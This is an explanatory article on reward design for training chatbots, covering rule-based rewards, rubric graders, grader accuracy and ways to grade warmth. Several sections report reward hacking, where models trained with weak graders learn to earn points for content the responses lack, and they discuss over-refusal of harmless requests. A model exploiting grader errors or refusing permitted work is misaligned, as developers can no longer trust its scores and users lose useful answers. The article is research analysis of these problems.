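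The rule-based model scored 97.1 and the helpful-only model 95.8, a small difference given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Stronger evidence that the rules improved safety comes from 790 unsafe prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 86% of the helpful-only model's responses as safe, compared with 95% for the rule-based model and 99% for the human-data model.

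Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same in all three models, but those tests don't measure whether answers became less warm or less well written.

### What the rules leave to people's preferences

Sparrow and OpenAI's method both use written rules for faults that rule writers can name in advance, such as threats, judgmental refusals or claims to have a body, and a preference score for everything that makes one acceptable answer better than another. For safe requests, OpenAI's rules mainly discourage refusal and a few other faults, so the preference score has to distinguish a thorough answer from a lazy one.

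OpenAI tested this arrangement by removing the preference score for safety-related prompts and training on the rule-based reward alone. The model then refused safe requests slightly more often. The small effect suggests that the rules alone could be mostly enough to teach the model when to answer and when to refuse. The test didn't measure the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show that the rules are enough for that too.

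The preference score doesn't always work against the rules. Sparrow broke more rules when trained on preferences alone, but one of OpenAI's smaller models became safer after reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone. Mu and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data rewarded politeness, and that polite responses tend to be safer. Sparrow's raters were trying to provoke violations, which may account for part of the difference.

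The division of labor also doesn't match the line between prohibitions and rules that require something. A hard refusal must contain an apology, and a soft refusal must contain one that acknowledges the user's feelings. Both requirements are specific enough that a grader can check for them much as it checks for an insult. The soft-refusal requirement even makes part of warmth checkable, although a formulaic "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" would satisfy the proposition.

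One of OpenAI's propositions, "Provides a complete and accurate response to the request", puts a positive aim in yes-or-no form. Under the policy, it is desired when the model should comply. The grader was less accurate on this proposition than on any other. Sparrow has a similar rule, that the agent "must clearly address the queries from the user". In both systems the preference score also rewards helpfulness, so neither check has to capture all of it.

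Mu and colleagues doubt that their method would transfer easily to subjective tasks such as writing a high-quality essay, for which explicit rules are hard to write. They propose that a rule could forbid something specific, such as slang, while human preferences could be used to judge the essay's coherence, which is hard to break into separate checks.

### Rewards at the laboratories since 2025

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to continue. For GPT-5, the company described a reward with a different structure. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply two scores:

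reward = h × s.

The score s measures how fully a response complies with the safety policy. It is 1 for full compliance, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The score h, also from 0 to 1, measures helpfulness. A response can score well on h by doing what the user asked or, where the policy rules that out, by explaining the refusal and offering a useful alternative.

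Adding scores lets a high score make up for a low one. In the made-up example, the malware response would have outscored the plain refusal if its preference score had been 4 instead of 1.5. The newer formula prevents this by multiplying, so a response with a severe violation gets zero reward, however helpful it is. An empty response also gets zero reward because its h is zero, so a model can't do well just by avoiding violations.

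The change affects even a simple refusal. Suppose the model declines to write the malware, then offers to help the student ask for a re-mark of the exam. That offer is a fault under the 2024 example policy, because a hard refusal must not add content beyond a brief refusal. Under the newer scheme, the offer raises h and so the reward.

OpenAI also replaced a fairly sharp rule with a vaguer one. Its earlier policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse requests that sought "advice or instructions" or came too close to doing so. The revised policy bases refusal on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted guidance. Graders will probably disagree more often about whether a response "materially" lowers the barrier than about whether a user asked for instructions, but the older rule blocked many harmless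 answers.

Yuan and colleagues trained two matched models, one to refuse and one with the new method, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method improved safety on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety elsewhere was similar, with a small decline on openly malicious requests. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of responses from the model trained with the new method safe, against 87% for the other model. They found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The two models also learned from different example answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new formula.

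*Gemini 2.5* describes a reward that keeps the older pairing of preferences and written criteria. Google combines a model of human preferences with a "critic", a language model that grades responses by fixed rubrics. Google lists six kinds of content that Gemini must not produce, but also says the model should fulfill the user's request whenever policy allows and should not assume bad intent when it refuses. The critic needs no new human data when Google revises a rubric, the same advantage OpenAI found in 2024.

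There is no settled way to combine the scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar pairing for image generators. A preference score measures overall visual appeal, while rubrics check whether the image matches the request and guard against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A plain weighted average of the two worked poorly, so the researchers had to find another way to balance them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores and an overall judgment of the response with a third component, ordinary code, for anything a program can check.

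The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved furthest from Sparrow's arrangement. For tasks that are easy to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes simple rule-based checks and test cases. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the preference reward model with a language model that grades responses using rubrics. The same model writes the responses, and reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its grading. Written criteria therefore guide the grading of open-ended quality too, and DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations. Because the model grades its own responses, it could miss the same weaknesses when grading that it missed when writing.

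## Are graders more accurate on prohibitions than on positive aims?

In published measurements, graders are at most slightly more accurate on prohibitions than on positive aims, and most of that difference comes from comparing precise prohibitions with vague aims. The most direct figures come from OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, in which Mu and colleagues measured the grader's accuracy on each of their 21 propositions.

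### Sorting OpenAI's propositions

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on 518 responses they had labeled by hand. On average, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. They didn't compare accuracy on wanted and unwanted features, but their policy specifies which features are wanted, so the comparison can be made from the published figures. Thirteen features are unwanted wherever the policy addresses them, and seven are wanted for at least one type of response. "Encourages the user to seek professional help" is left out of both groups because the policy requires it in soft refusals and discourages it in hard ones. Mu and colleagues don't report the averages below, which are calculated here from the largest grader's results.

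| Features | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 13 | 94.3% |
| Wanted | 7 | 92.6% |
| Wanted, leaving out "complete and accurate response" | 6 | 94.2% |

One broad aim, that a response be complete and accurate, accounts for nearly the whole gap. The grader judged this feature correctly only 82.9% of the time. Its place in the wanted group is also debatable, because the policy treats a complete answer as unacceptable when the model should refuse outright. Moving it to the unwanted group reverses the gap, with accuracy of 93.5% on unwanted features and 94.2% on wanted ones. Since the direction of the gap depends on how one feature is classified, the gap is poor evidence that graders are more accurate on one group than the other.

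Accuracy varies much more within each group than between them.

| Unwanted feature | Accuracy | Wanted feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 99.6% | Disclaimer | 99.1% |
| Insulting language | 99.2% | Statement of inability to comply | 98.3% |
| Judgmental language | 91.2% | Short apology | 90.9% |
| Specific solutions beyond seeking help | 86.2% | Gentle encouragement to seek help | 87.9% |

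Insulting and judgmental language are the closest match here for the rules against insults and preachiness in the student's case. Both are unwanted and both concern tone, yet the grader did eight points worse on judgmental language than on insulting language, more than four times the gap between the two groups. This is probably because "judgmental" is vaguer, but precision doesn't explain every result. A short apology seems as definite as anything on the list, and the grader still did worse on it than on an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state (98.3%), perhaps because of the word "short".

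All of these figures probably overstate accuracy somewhat. Mu and colleagues tuned the grader's instructions on the same 518 responses. The responses may also contain fewer borderline cases than ordinary conversation does, because a language model wrote them to display chosen features.

### When violations are rare

A grader can score well on a prohibition without recognizing any violations if violations are rare. On threatening language, OpenAI's two middle-sized graders were right about 97.6% of the time, while the smallest was right 2.85% of the time. If about 2.4% of the responses contained a threat, a grader that always answered "no" would be right 97.6% of the time, and one that always answered "yes" would be right 2.4% of the time. The three results are close to those figures, so these graders may have been giving nearly the same answer every time.

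The largest grader reached 99.6%, so it must have recognized most of the threats, but only the two points above 97.6% reflect skill. The figures for disallowed content follow the same pattern. The smallest grader scored 7.4% and the middle two about 93%, which suggests that roughly 7% of the responses contained such content. The largest grader scored 96.9%, so it made a little under half as many mistakes as a grader that always answered "no". That is useful but less impressive than 96.9% sounds.

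Rarity matters even more when the grader raises an alarm. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses contain disallowed content, and that a grader is right 96.9% of the time both when the content is there and when it isn't. Among 10,000 responses, the results would be roughly these:

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Does not | 307 | 9,593 | 9,900 |

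Only 97 of the 404 flags are correct, or 24%. In general, if a is the grader's accuracy on both kinds of response and v is the share of responses that violate the rule, the share of flags that are correct is

a·v / (a·v + (1 − a)(1 − v)).

With the same grader, the share of flags that are correct is 93% if 30% of responses violate the rule, and 3% if 0.1% do. As training succeeds and the model breaks the rule less often, a growing share of the grader's flags therefore fall on responses that follow the rule, even if the grader gets no worse. Random false alarms mostly slow learning, but repeated false alarms on one kind of harmless response, such as a frank answer about drug doses, teach the model to avoid giving it.

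Rarity causes this problem for both prohibitions and positive aims. If nearly every response already mentions the resit deadline, omissions are rare, and most of the omissions a grader reports could be false alarms. But developers usually apply prohibitions to models that seldom break them, while responses are likely to split more evenly between warm and not warm. Plain accuracy therefore tends to overstate how well graders check prohibitions.

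A study can also have the opposite imbalance. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, tested five leading models as graders of answers to 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Native speakers wrote the positive criteria before they saw the answers to be graded. They then read each answer and added negative criteria for the errors they found in it, so a grader that always reported an error would be right on every negative criterion. The design can therefore show when a grader misses an error, but not when it reports an error that isn't there.

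One question asked what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, whose everyday names come from their red and green colors. One answer earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for six errors, including giving the name for 250 dinars as the name for the 25,000 note. The criterion that penalizes this mix-up is very precise because its author had that specific mistake in mind. One positive criterion asks for authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, which are much harder to define. Comparing the study's positive and negative criteria would again confuse the effect of polarity with that of precision.

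### One general prohibition against several specific ones

Glaese and colleagues varied how precise the rules were but kept them all as prohibitions. They compared Sparrow's specific rules about harm, such as those against threats and stereotypes, with a single general rule that begins "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". People held 1,078 conversations with the chatbot before its training, trying to make it break one specific rule in about half of them and the general rule in the rest. Two other people then independently judged each conversation against every rule.

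The raters agreed more about the specific rules than about the general rule. Glaese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules and 0.37 for whether it broke the general rule. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't quite overlap. All of these rules are prohibitions, so the distinction between prohibitions and positive aims can't explain the difference.

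The comparison isn't perfectly even. Glaese and colleagues merged the verdicts on specific rules into one, so two raters who both saw a violation counted as agreeing even if they blamed different rules. And 0.53 is only moderate agreement. Splitting harm into short, separate prohibitions helped, but deciding whether a response broke a rule still took judgment.

Specific rules also helped an automatic grader. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same conversations and labels. One took the text of a rule as input and estimated whether the chatbot had broken it, while the other estimated only whether the conversation was unsafe. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violating conversation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't rise just because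 violations are rare. The classifier given the rules scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half as much training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rules helped more with less data. The classifiers also differed in design, so the wording of the rules may not account for the whole gap.

When people tried to break the general rule, at least 19 of their 566 conversations turned up harms that none of the specific rules covered, involving misinformation and hazardous information. But they seldom asked for financial advice, even though their instructions listed it among the harms. A developer who wants reliable verdicts should write specific prohibitions, but may still need a general one to discover which specific ones are missing.

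Evidence from rubrics that mix positive and negative criteria supports the same conclusion. In Abdoli and colleagues' study, all five graders differed more from the human scores on questions about culture than on questions about language, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, even though the rubrics had the same format. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a grader can check a verb form or a grammatical construction against the text, but needs a native speaker's unspoken knowledge to judge whether a cultural reference is authentic. Only one expert scored each answer, so some of the disagreement may reflect that expert's own taste.

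### Criteria that take points away

Graders can get negative criteria wrong even when they correctly recognize whether the fault is present. Many rubrics include criteria that describe something bad and carry negative points, such as "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information". The correct verdict for a good response is that such a criterion is *not* met, but a grader that treats "met" as a mark of approval will mark it as met.

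Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, use unusually long instructions to guard against the mistake. Their rubrics cover 649 Chinese legal questions and contain 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The instructions tell the grader to decide whether the response matches the description, not whether the response is good. They include two worked examples, one of which requires the grader to mark a concise answer "false" on the criterion "the expression is verbose". The instructions also explain the rule again, and their last line states whether the criterion is negative. Chen and colleagues evidently expected confusion, but their warnings are weaker evidence of it than a count of misread criteria would be.

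This mistake can make training favor the worse response. One legal question in the set concerns a man who gave money to a friend and later sued for its return as a loan. A criterion worth −8 points is met if the response accepts without question that the two had agreed on a loan. If one response challenges that assumption and another accepts it, a correct grader gives them 0 and −8. A grader that reads "met" as praise gives them −8 and 0, so training would favor the response with the error. Excessive generosity on a positive criterion does less damage here, because passing both responses removes the difference between their scores but doesn't reverse it.

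Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC REWARDS FROM ITEM RESPONSE THEORY*, use a different safeguard. They give the grader separate instructions for negative criteria, which they call pitfalls, and have it answer PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT. They don't give it the points. Code then converts PRESENT to 0 and NOT_PRESENT to 1, so the grader doesn't have to determine whether a "yes" counts for or against the response.

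Even these instructions get awkward when the fault is an omission. The grader must answer PRESENT if the response contains the bad thing or leaves out what the pitfall requires. For the pitfall "does not mention the resit deadline", the grader would have to answer PRESENT because the deadline is absent. The author could avoid this by writing "mentions the resit deadline" and giving it positive points.

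Graders don't fully agree with experts even when given careful instructions. Chen and colleagues had three legal experts score six models' answers to 50 questions, and the automatic grader agreed with the experts on 79% of individual verdicts. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.589. These two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so rare violations are not inflating this result as they can with OpenAI's. But the 79% combines positive and negative criteria, so it can't be used to tell which kind the grader handled better.

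### Mistakes that training finds

An accuracy figure describes a grader's performance on a fixed set of responses, but during training the responses shift toward whatever the grader rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues studied how this shift affects grading errors. They used a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a reference. They first compared cheaper graders with the panel's majority verdicts on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts.

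| Grader | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Wrong passes, medical | Wrong passes, science | Wrong fails, medical | Wrong fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
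| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The percentages are shares of all verdicts. Every grader passed criteria that the panel failed more often than it failed criteria that the panel passed, and this imbalance was largest among the weaker graders. The panel can also be wrong. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another.

A grader that usually agrees with the panel can still give many undeserved rewards. Suppose the panel would pass 30 of every 100 medical criteria. By the figures in the table, GPT-4o-mini would pass about 23 of those 30 and about 10 of the other 70. Almost a third of its passes would then be wrong, even though it agrees with the panel on 83% of verdicts.

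Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps of training, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to pass and asked how many of them all three panel members rejected. They call this share, weighted by the points at stake, the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = points for new passes that the whole panel rejects / points for all new passes.

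If the model newly earns criteria worth 5, 3, 1 and 1 points, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3 and one of those worth 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%. The measure is conservative because it counts a pass as rejected only when all three panel members reject it.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the model was newly earning points for was missing from its responses. The weak grader's reward kept climbing while the panel's score for the same responses leveled off. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Repeating the weak-grader medical run with models two and four times as large gave much the same result, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

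Results were consistent with the panel's on an outside test, HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the detail.

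Mahmoud and colleagues studied how the graders went wrong by having GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 undeserved passes, then sorting the descriptions into categories. The shares come from their analysis, and the examples below apply their categories to the student's email.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a criterion with several parts when the response meets only some | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the deadline and a request for a meeting, but the email has only the request |
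| Treating something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | The email asks for a meeting "soon", and the grader infers the deadline |
| Accepting something related or merely on the same topic | 29.4% | The email mentions registration but not when it closes |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. They also barely changed during training. Stronger graders therefore seem to make the same types of mistakes less often. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was marking a two-part criterion as met when only one part was. Whoever writes the criterion can prevent much of this by splitting it in two.

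Many of these were specific positive requirements, which ought to be easy to check, but a grader that reads loosely can apparently misjudge even a precise criterion. All the criteria in this study carried positive points, so the results don't show whether training would expose as many grading mistakes on negatively scored prohibitions. If graders tend to see things that aren't quite there, they should flag forbidden content too often, but if they tend to be generous to the response, they should miss violations. Four of the five graders in Abdoli and colleagues' study gave higher scores than the human experts on rubrics with many penalties. That fits generosity, but the higher scores could also have come from passing too many positive criteria.

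Consulting three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write ten responses to a prompt, and measured how probable the model found each response with and without the rubric. The average difference per token is

Δ = log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and rubric).

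Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak grader, Δ stopped improving partway through training, while the reward still gave no reason to stop training.

### How accurate does a training grader need to be?

A more recent paper seems to give the opposite advice. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 models as graders, selected 12, and used them to train small models on medical, legal and financial questions. Three leading models then scored the results. Grading 1,000 medical tasks would cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Google's freely available Gemma 4 26B. Yet models trained with Gemma as the grader averaged within one percentage point of the best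 result from any tested grader.

Agreement with the leading models did not reliably identify the best grader for training. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which is high only if a grader passes most of the criteria that the reference passes and few others. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but training with Gemma produced one of the best models, while training with Qwen left the model worse than before. Very poor agreement was a clearer warning, since a grader with an F1 of 0.54 gave weak results and the smallest model trained with it ended up well below its starting point.

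Part of the explanation is that a mistake cancels out if the grader makes it for every response to the same prompt, because only the differences in reward affect training. Random mistakes partly cancel too. Suppose one response truly meets 14 of 20 criteria and another meets 10, and the grader has a 10% chance of getting each verdict wrong. The expected totals are 13.2 and 10, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2, but the better response will usually still score higher. Similarly, on the legal benchmark, Chen and colleagues' grader matched experts on only 79% of verdicts but ranked pairs of models the same way as the experts 90% of the time.

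Mistakes that the model can cause at will do not cancel out. If a grader passes any response that touches on the right topic, a model that learns to touch on many topics benefits from every one of those mistakes, while other responses benefit from few. Two graders with the same F1 can differ greatly in how many mistakes a model can exploit this way, because F1 counts mistakes without regard to which responses benefit. This would reconcile the two papers, although Plesner and colleagues didn't test specifically for exploitation and measured agreement only on fixed responses.

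The two papers also conflict less than their titles suggest. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, was not among the 12 that Plesner and colleagues used, and both teams found that a sufficiently poor grader can do real harm. Some inexpensive graders now agree closely with leading models, so a cheap grader is no longer necessarily a weak one. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the training results. The cheapest graders were less dependable, and on the full set of medical questions the lowest-cost choice achieved only 46% of the available improvement. A developer would still need trial runs to find out which inexpensive graders are safe to use.

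The rubrics in Plesner and colleagues' experiments included both penalties and rewards, so inexpensive graders can evidently handle a mixture. But because the final scores combine the two, we can't tell from them whether mistakes on penalties did more or less damage than mistakes on rewards.

### Judging the whole response

Precise written rules are not always easier to grade. When Ryu and colleagues chose a grader for their experiments, they compared five candidates with the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Agreement was highest when the graders were simply asked which response was better. The table gives the correlations for four of the tasks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

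| Candidate grader | Overall preference | Rubric criteria | Factual correctness | Nothing unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.796 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.348 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.846 | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.849 | 0.735 | 0.542 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (chosen) | 0.853 | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.534 |

All five candidates agreed with the stronger models most closely, and fairly consistently, on which response was better overall. Four of the five agreed least on the prohibition on unnecessary sentences, and were much less consistent about which sentences could be cut.

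A likely reason is that comparing responses doesn't require a cutoff, while judging whether a sentence is unnecessary does. A positive aim can therefore be easier to grade by comparison than a vague prohibition is to grade with a yes or no, even though examples like "be helpful" and "do not insult the user" would suggest that prohibitions are easier.

The evidence for this is thin. Ryu and colleagues used only 40 responses, all to medical prompts and all from one model before training. The correlations measure agreement with other language models rather than with people, and those models may share a bias toward, for example, confident prose. The tasks also differ in how often the correct answer is obvious, and two responses of very different quality are easy to rank. The instructions told the grader to weigh rubric coverage, necessity and factual correctness, so its preference wasn't purely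 an impression. High agreement on these responses also doesn't guarantee high agreement on responses produced later in training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with its panel on 83% of medical verdicts before training began, but by the end most of the new passes it gave were wrong.

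## How can helpfulness or warmth be graded with a rubric?

A developer can grade an open-ended aim such as helpfulness or warmth in three main ways: replace the aim with specific requirements, have the grader pick the better of two responses, or have it rate one response on a scale. Specific requirements are the easiest to check, but a response can meet all of them without being helpful or warm. Comparisons and scales assess the aim more directly but depend more on the grader's own idea of helpfulness or warmth.

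Four replies to the student who failed the statistics exam show the difference. Suppose each contains the same good draft email, and only the opening varies:

- **Formulaic:** "I'm sorry to hear you're going through this."
- **Specific:** "Failing an exam is discouraging, and writing to your tutor now is a sensible step."
- **Effusive:** five sentences of sympathy, ending with "No exam could ever measure how wonderful you are."
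- **Practical:** "You don't have to explain the result to ask for a meeting, so the draft leaves it out."

Many readers would probably find the specific reply the warmest and the effusive one excessive. The practical reply never mentions feelings, but it spares the student an awkward confession, which is arguably the kindest act in any of the four replies.

### Replacing warmth with specific requirements

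"Acknowledges the student's feelings" is an obvious first criterion and is easy to check. OpenAI's rules for soft refusals include a similar requirement, and Mu and colleagues found that graders are more accurate on specific questions like this than on a whole policy. But the formulaic, specific and effusive replies all pass, and only the practical reply fails. A grader could apply this criterion correctly every time and still give a stock phrase a higher reward than a considerate reply.

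The rubric's author can add criteria to catch these faults. The formulaic reply would fail "Refers to something the student said", at least until the model learns to write "I'm sorry to hear you failed your statistics exam." The effusive reply would fail a limit of two sentences of sympathy. Each addition fixes a known fault, but the rubric increasingly describes one way of being warm to one student. A more distressed student might need more than two sentences of sympathy.

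One response to this problem is to write new criteria for every message. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2026 system in which a model reads the conversation so far and writes a rubric for the next reply. The rubric has three weighted categories: cognitive, affective and proactive empathy (roughly, understanding the person, responding to their feelings and offering help). The model must justify each weight by what the person seems to need at that point. For a student in a hurry, it could give most of the weight to proactive empathy, and the practical reply would score well. This moves the difficult judgment to the model that writes the rubric, which makes it before anyone has seen a reply.

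*EMPA* (2026), a method for evaluating empathy over a whole conversation, addresses formulaic sympathy. The grader must look for stock templates, piled-up metaphors and overelaborate literary language, which its designers consider characteristic of language models. It also records progress and regression separately, so one reply can earn credit for understanding the person and a penalty for overdoing it. This should catch the effusive reply, but "formulaic" is about as vague as "preachy", so the grader loses some of the certainty that made the original criterion attractive.

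### Who writes the requirements?

HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, breaks helpfulness down in the same way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion adds points for a good feature or subtracts them for a fault. Some criteria leave room for judgment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." One of the physicians' criteria for this case is that the response should not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text, and physicians could disagree about how much text is too much.

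Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to test whether rubrics make graders agree more with medical practitioners. They paired answers that practitioners had approved with versions they had altered, and had graders of several sizes score both from 1 to 10. Every grader scored the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest graders improved most. The alterations may be easier to catch with a rubric than the differences between two ordinary answers, so the benefit in training could be smaller.

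Physicians can't write criteria for every training prompt, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models do it. The models worked from a reference answer to each question and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a likely mistake. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. An essential criterion therefore requires the response to recommend about 150, and one labeled important requires it to explain why the first dose is only partial. The grader needs little medical knowledge to check either criterion because the reference answer supplies it, but if the reference answer is wrong, the rubric will be wrong too.

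In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model with different sources of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
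| Rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own when the model had a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the main medical results. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that models learn to exploit this grader, so part of the improvement may come from exploiting it. Exploiting the grader can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method beat direct ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

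In a separate test, the model scored 37.2% whether or not the rubrics included pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that these criteria were too generic, because writing a useful one requires knowing which mistakes a model is likely to make.

A model can learn which mistakes are likely by reading sample answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), four small models first answered each instruction. A larger model then read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned these failures into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. This produced checklists for 130,000 instructions. For each question, a grader scored the response from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. Where a program could test the requirement exactly, they included its result in the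 average. They then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses.

Training with checklists was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On two tests of following detailed instructions, the share of FollowBench tasks on which the model satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and its InFoBench score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the same grader scored responses without a checklist, the InFoBench score fell to 76.1%. But on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a rival's in general conversation, checklists raised the win rate only from 33.5% to 36.2%, while training on a preference reward model raised it to 44.8%. Checklists seem better for teaching a model to do everything the user asked, and preference rewards for making it generally appealing.

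The researchers covered tone in much less detail. Early in the project, models learned to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It asks whether the response addresses the request without irrelevant material, and whether it suits the context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality". The grade for warmth in a reply to the student would therefore depend largely on the second half of this requirement.

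Rubrics can also make a grader less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two responses to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the question alone. When it saw sample responses before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

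Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics. They split any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses met, since it did little to separate good responses from bad. They also removed duplicates and any criterion that favored a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3%. The pattern was similar on ordinary conversations with recorded human preferences, a test that is closer to judging warmth. GPT-4o agreed with people 67.1% of the time with no rubric, 64.7% with one based on sample responses, and 73.7% with a refined one. Under this procedure, "acknowledges the student's feelings" would soon be split into narrower criteria, because nearly every reply would meet it.

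### Choosing the warmer of two replies

A grader can judge which of two replies is warmer without defining warmth or setting a cutoff for how much is enough. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of comparison to replace human judgments of harm. A language model received a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 principles, picked at random, and chose the response that fitted the principle better. Under one principle, the better response was the one given in a "more friendly, amiable, conscientious, and socially acceptable manner".

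The system recorded how probable the model found each choice and used 182,831 such comparisons to train a preference reward model. If the grader gives probability p to response A being better than response B, the reward model is trained toward scores s with

s(A) − s(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If a grader is 80% sure that the specific reply is friendlier than the formulaic one, the specific reply should score about 1.39 higher. The formula sets only the difference between the two scores, so no particular score means "warm enough".

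Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than earlier models trained on human judgments of harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show that a principle can replace human judgments of helpfulness.

A principle that always favors the friendlier response also sets no limit on friendliness. With too much training, the model began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts, where effusiveness is even less suitable than in the reply to the student. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

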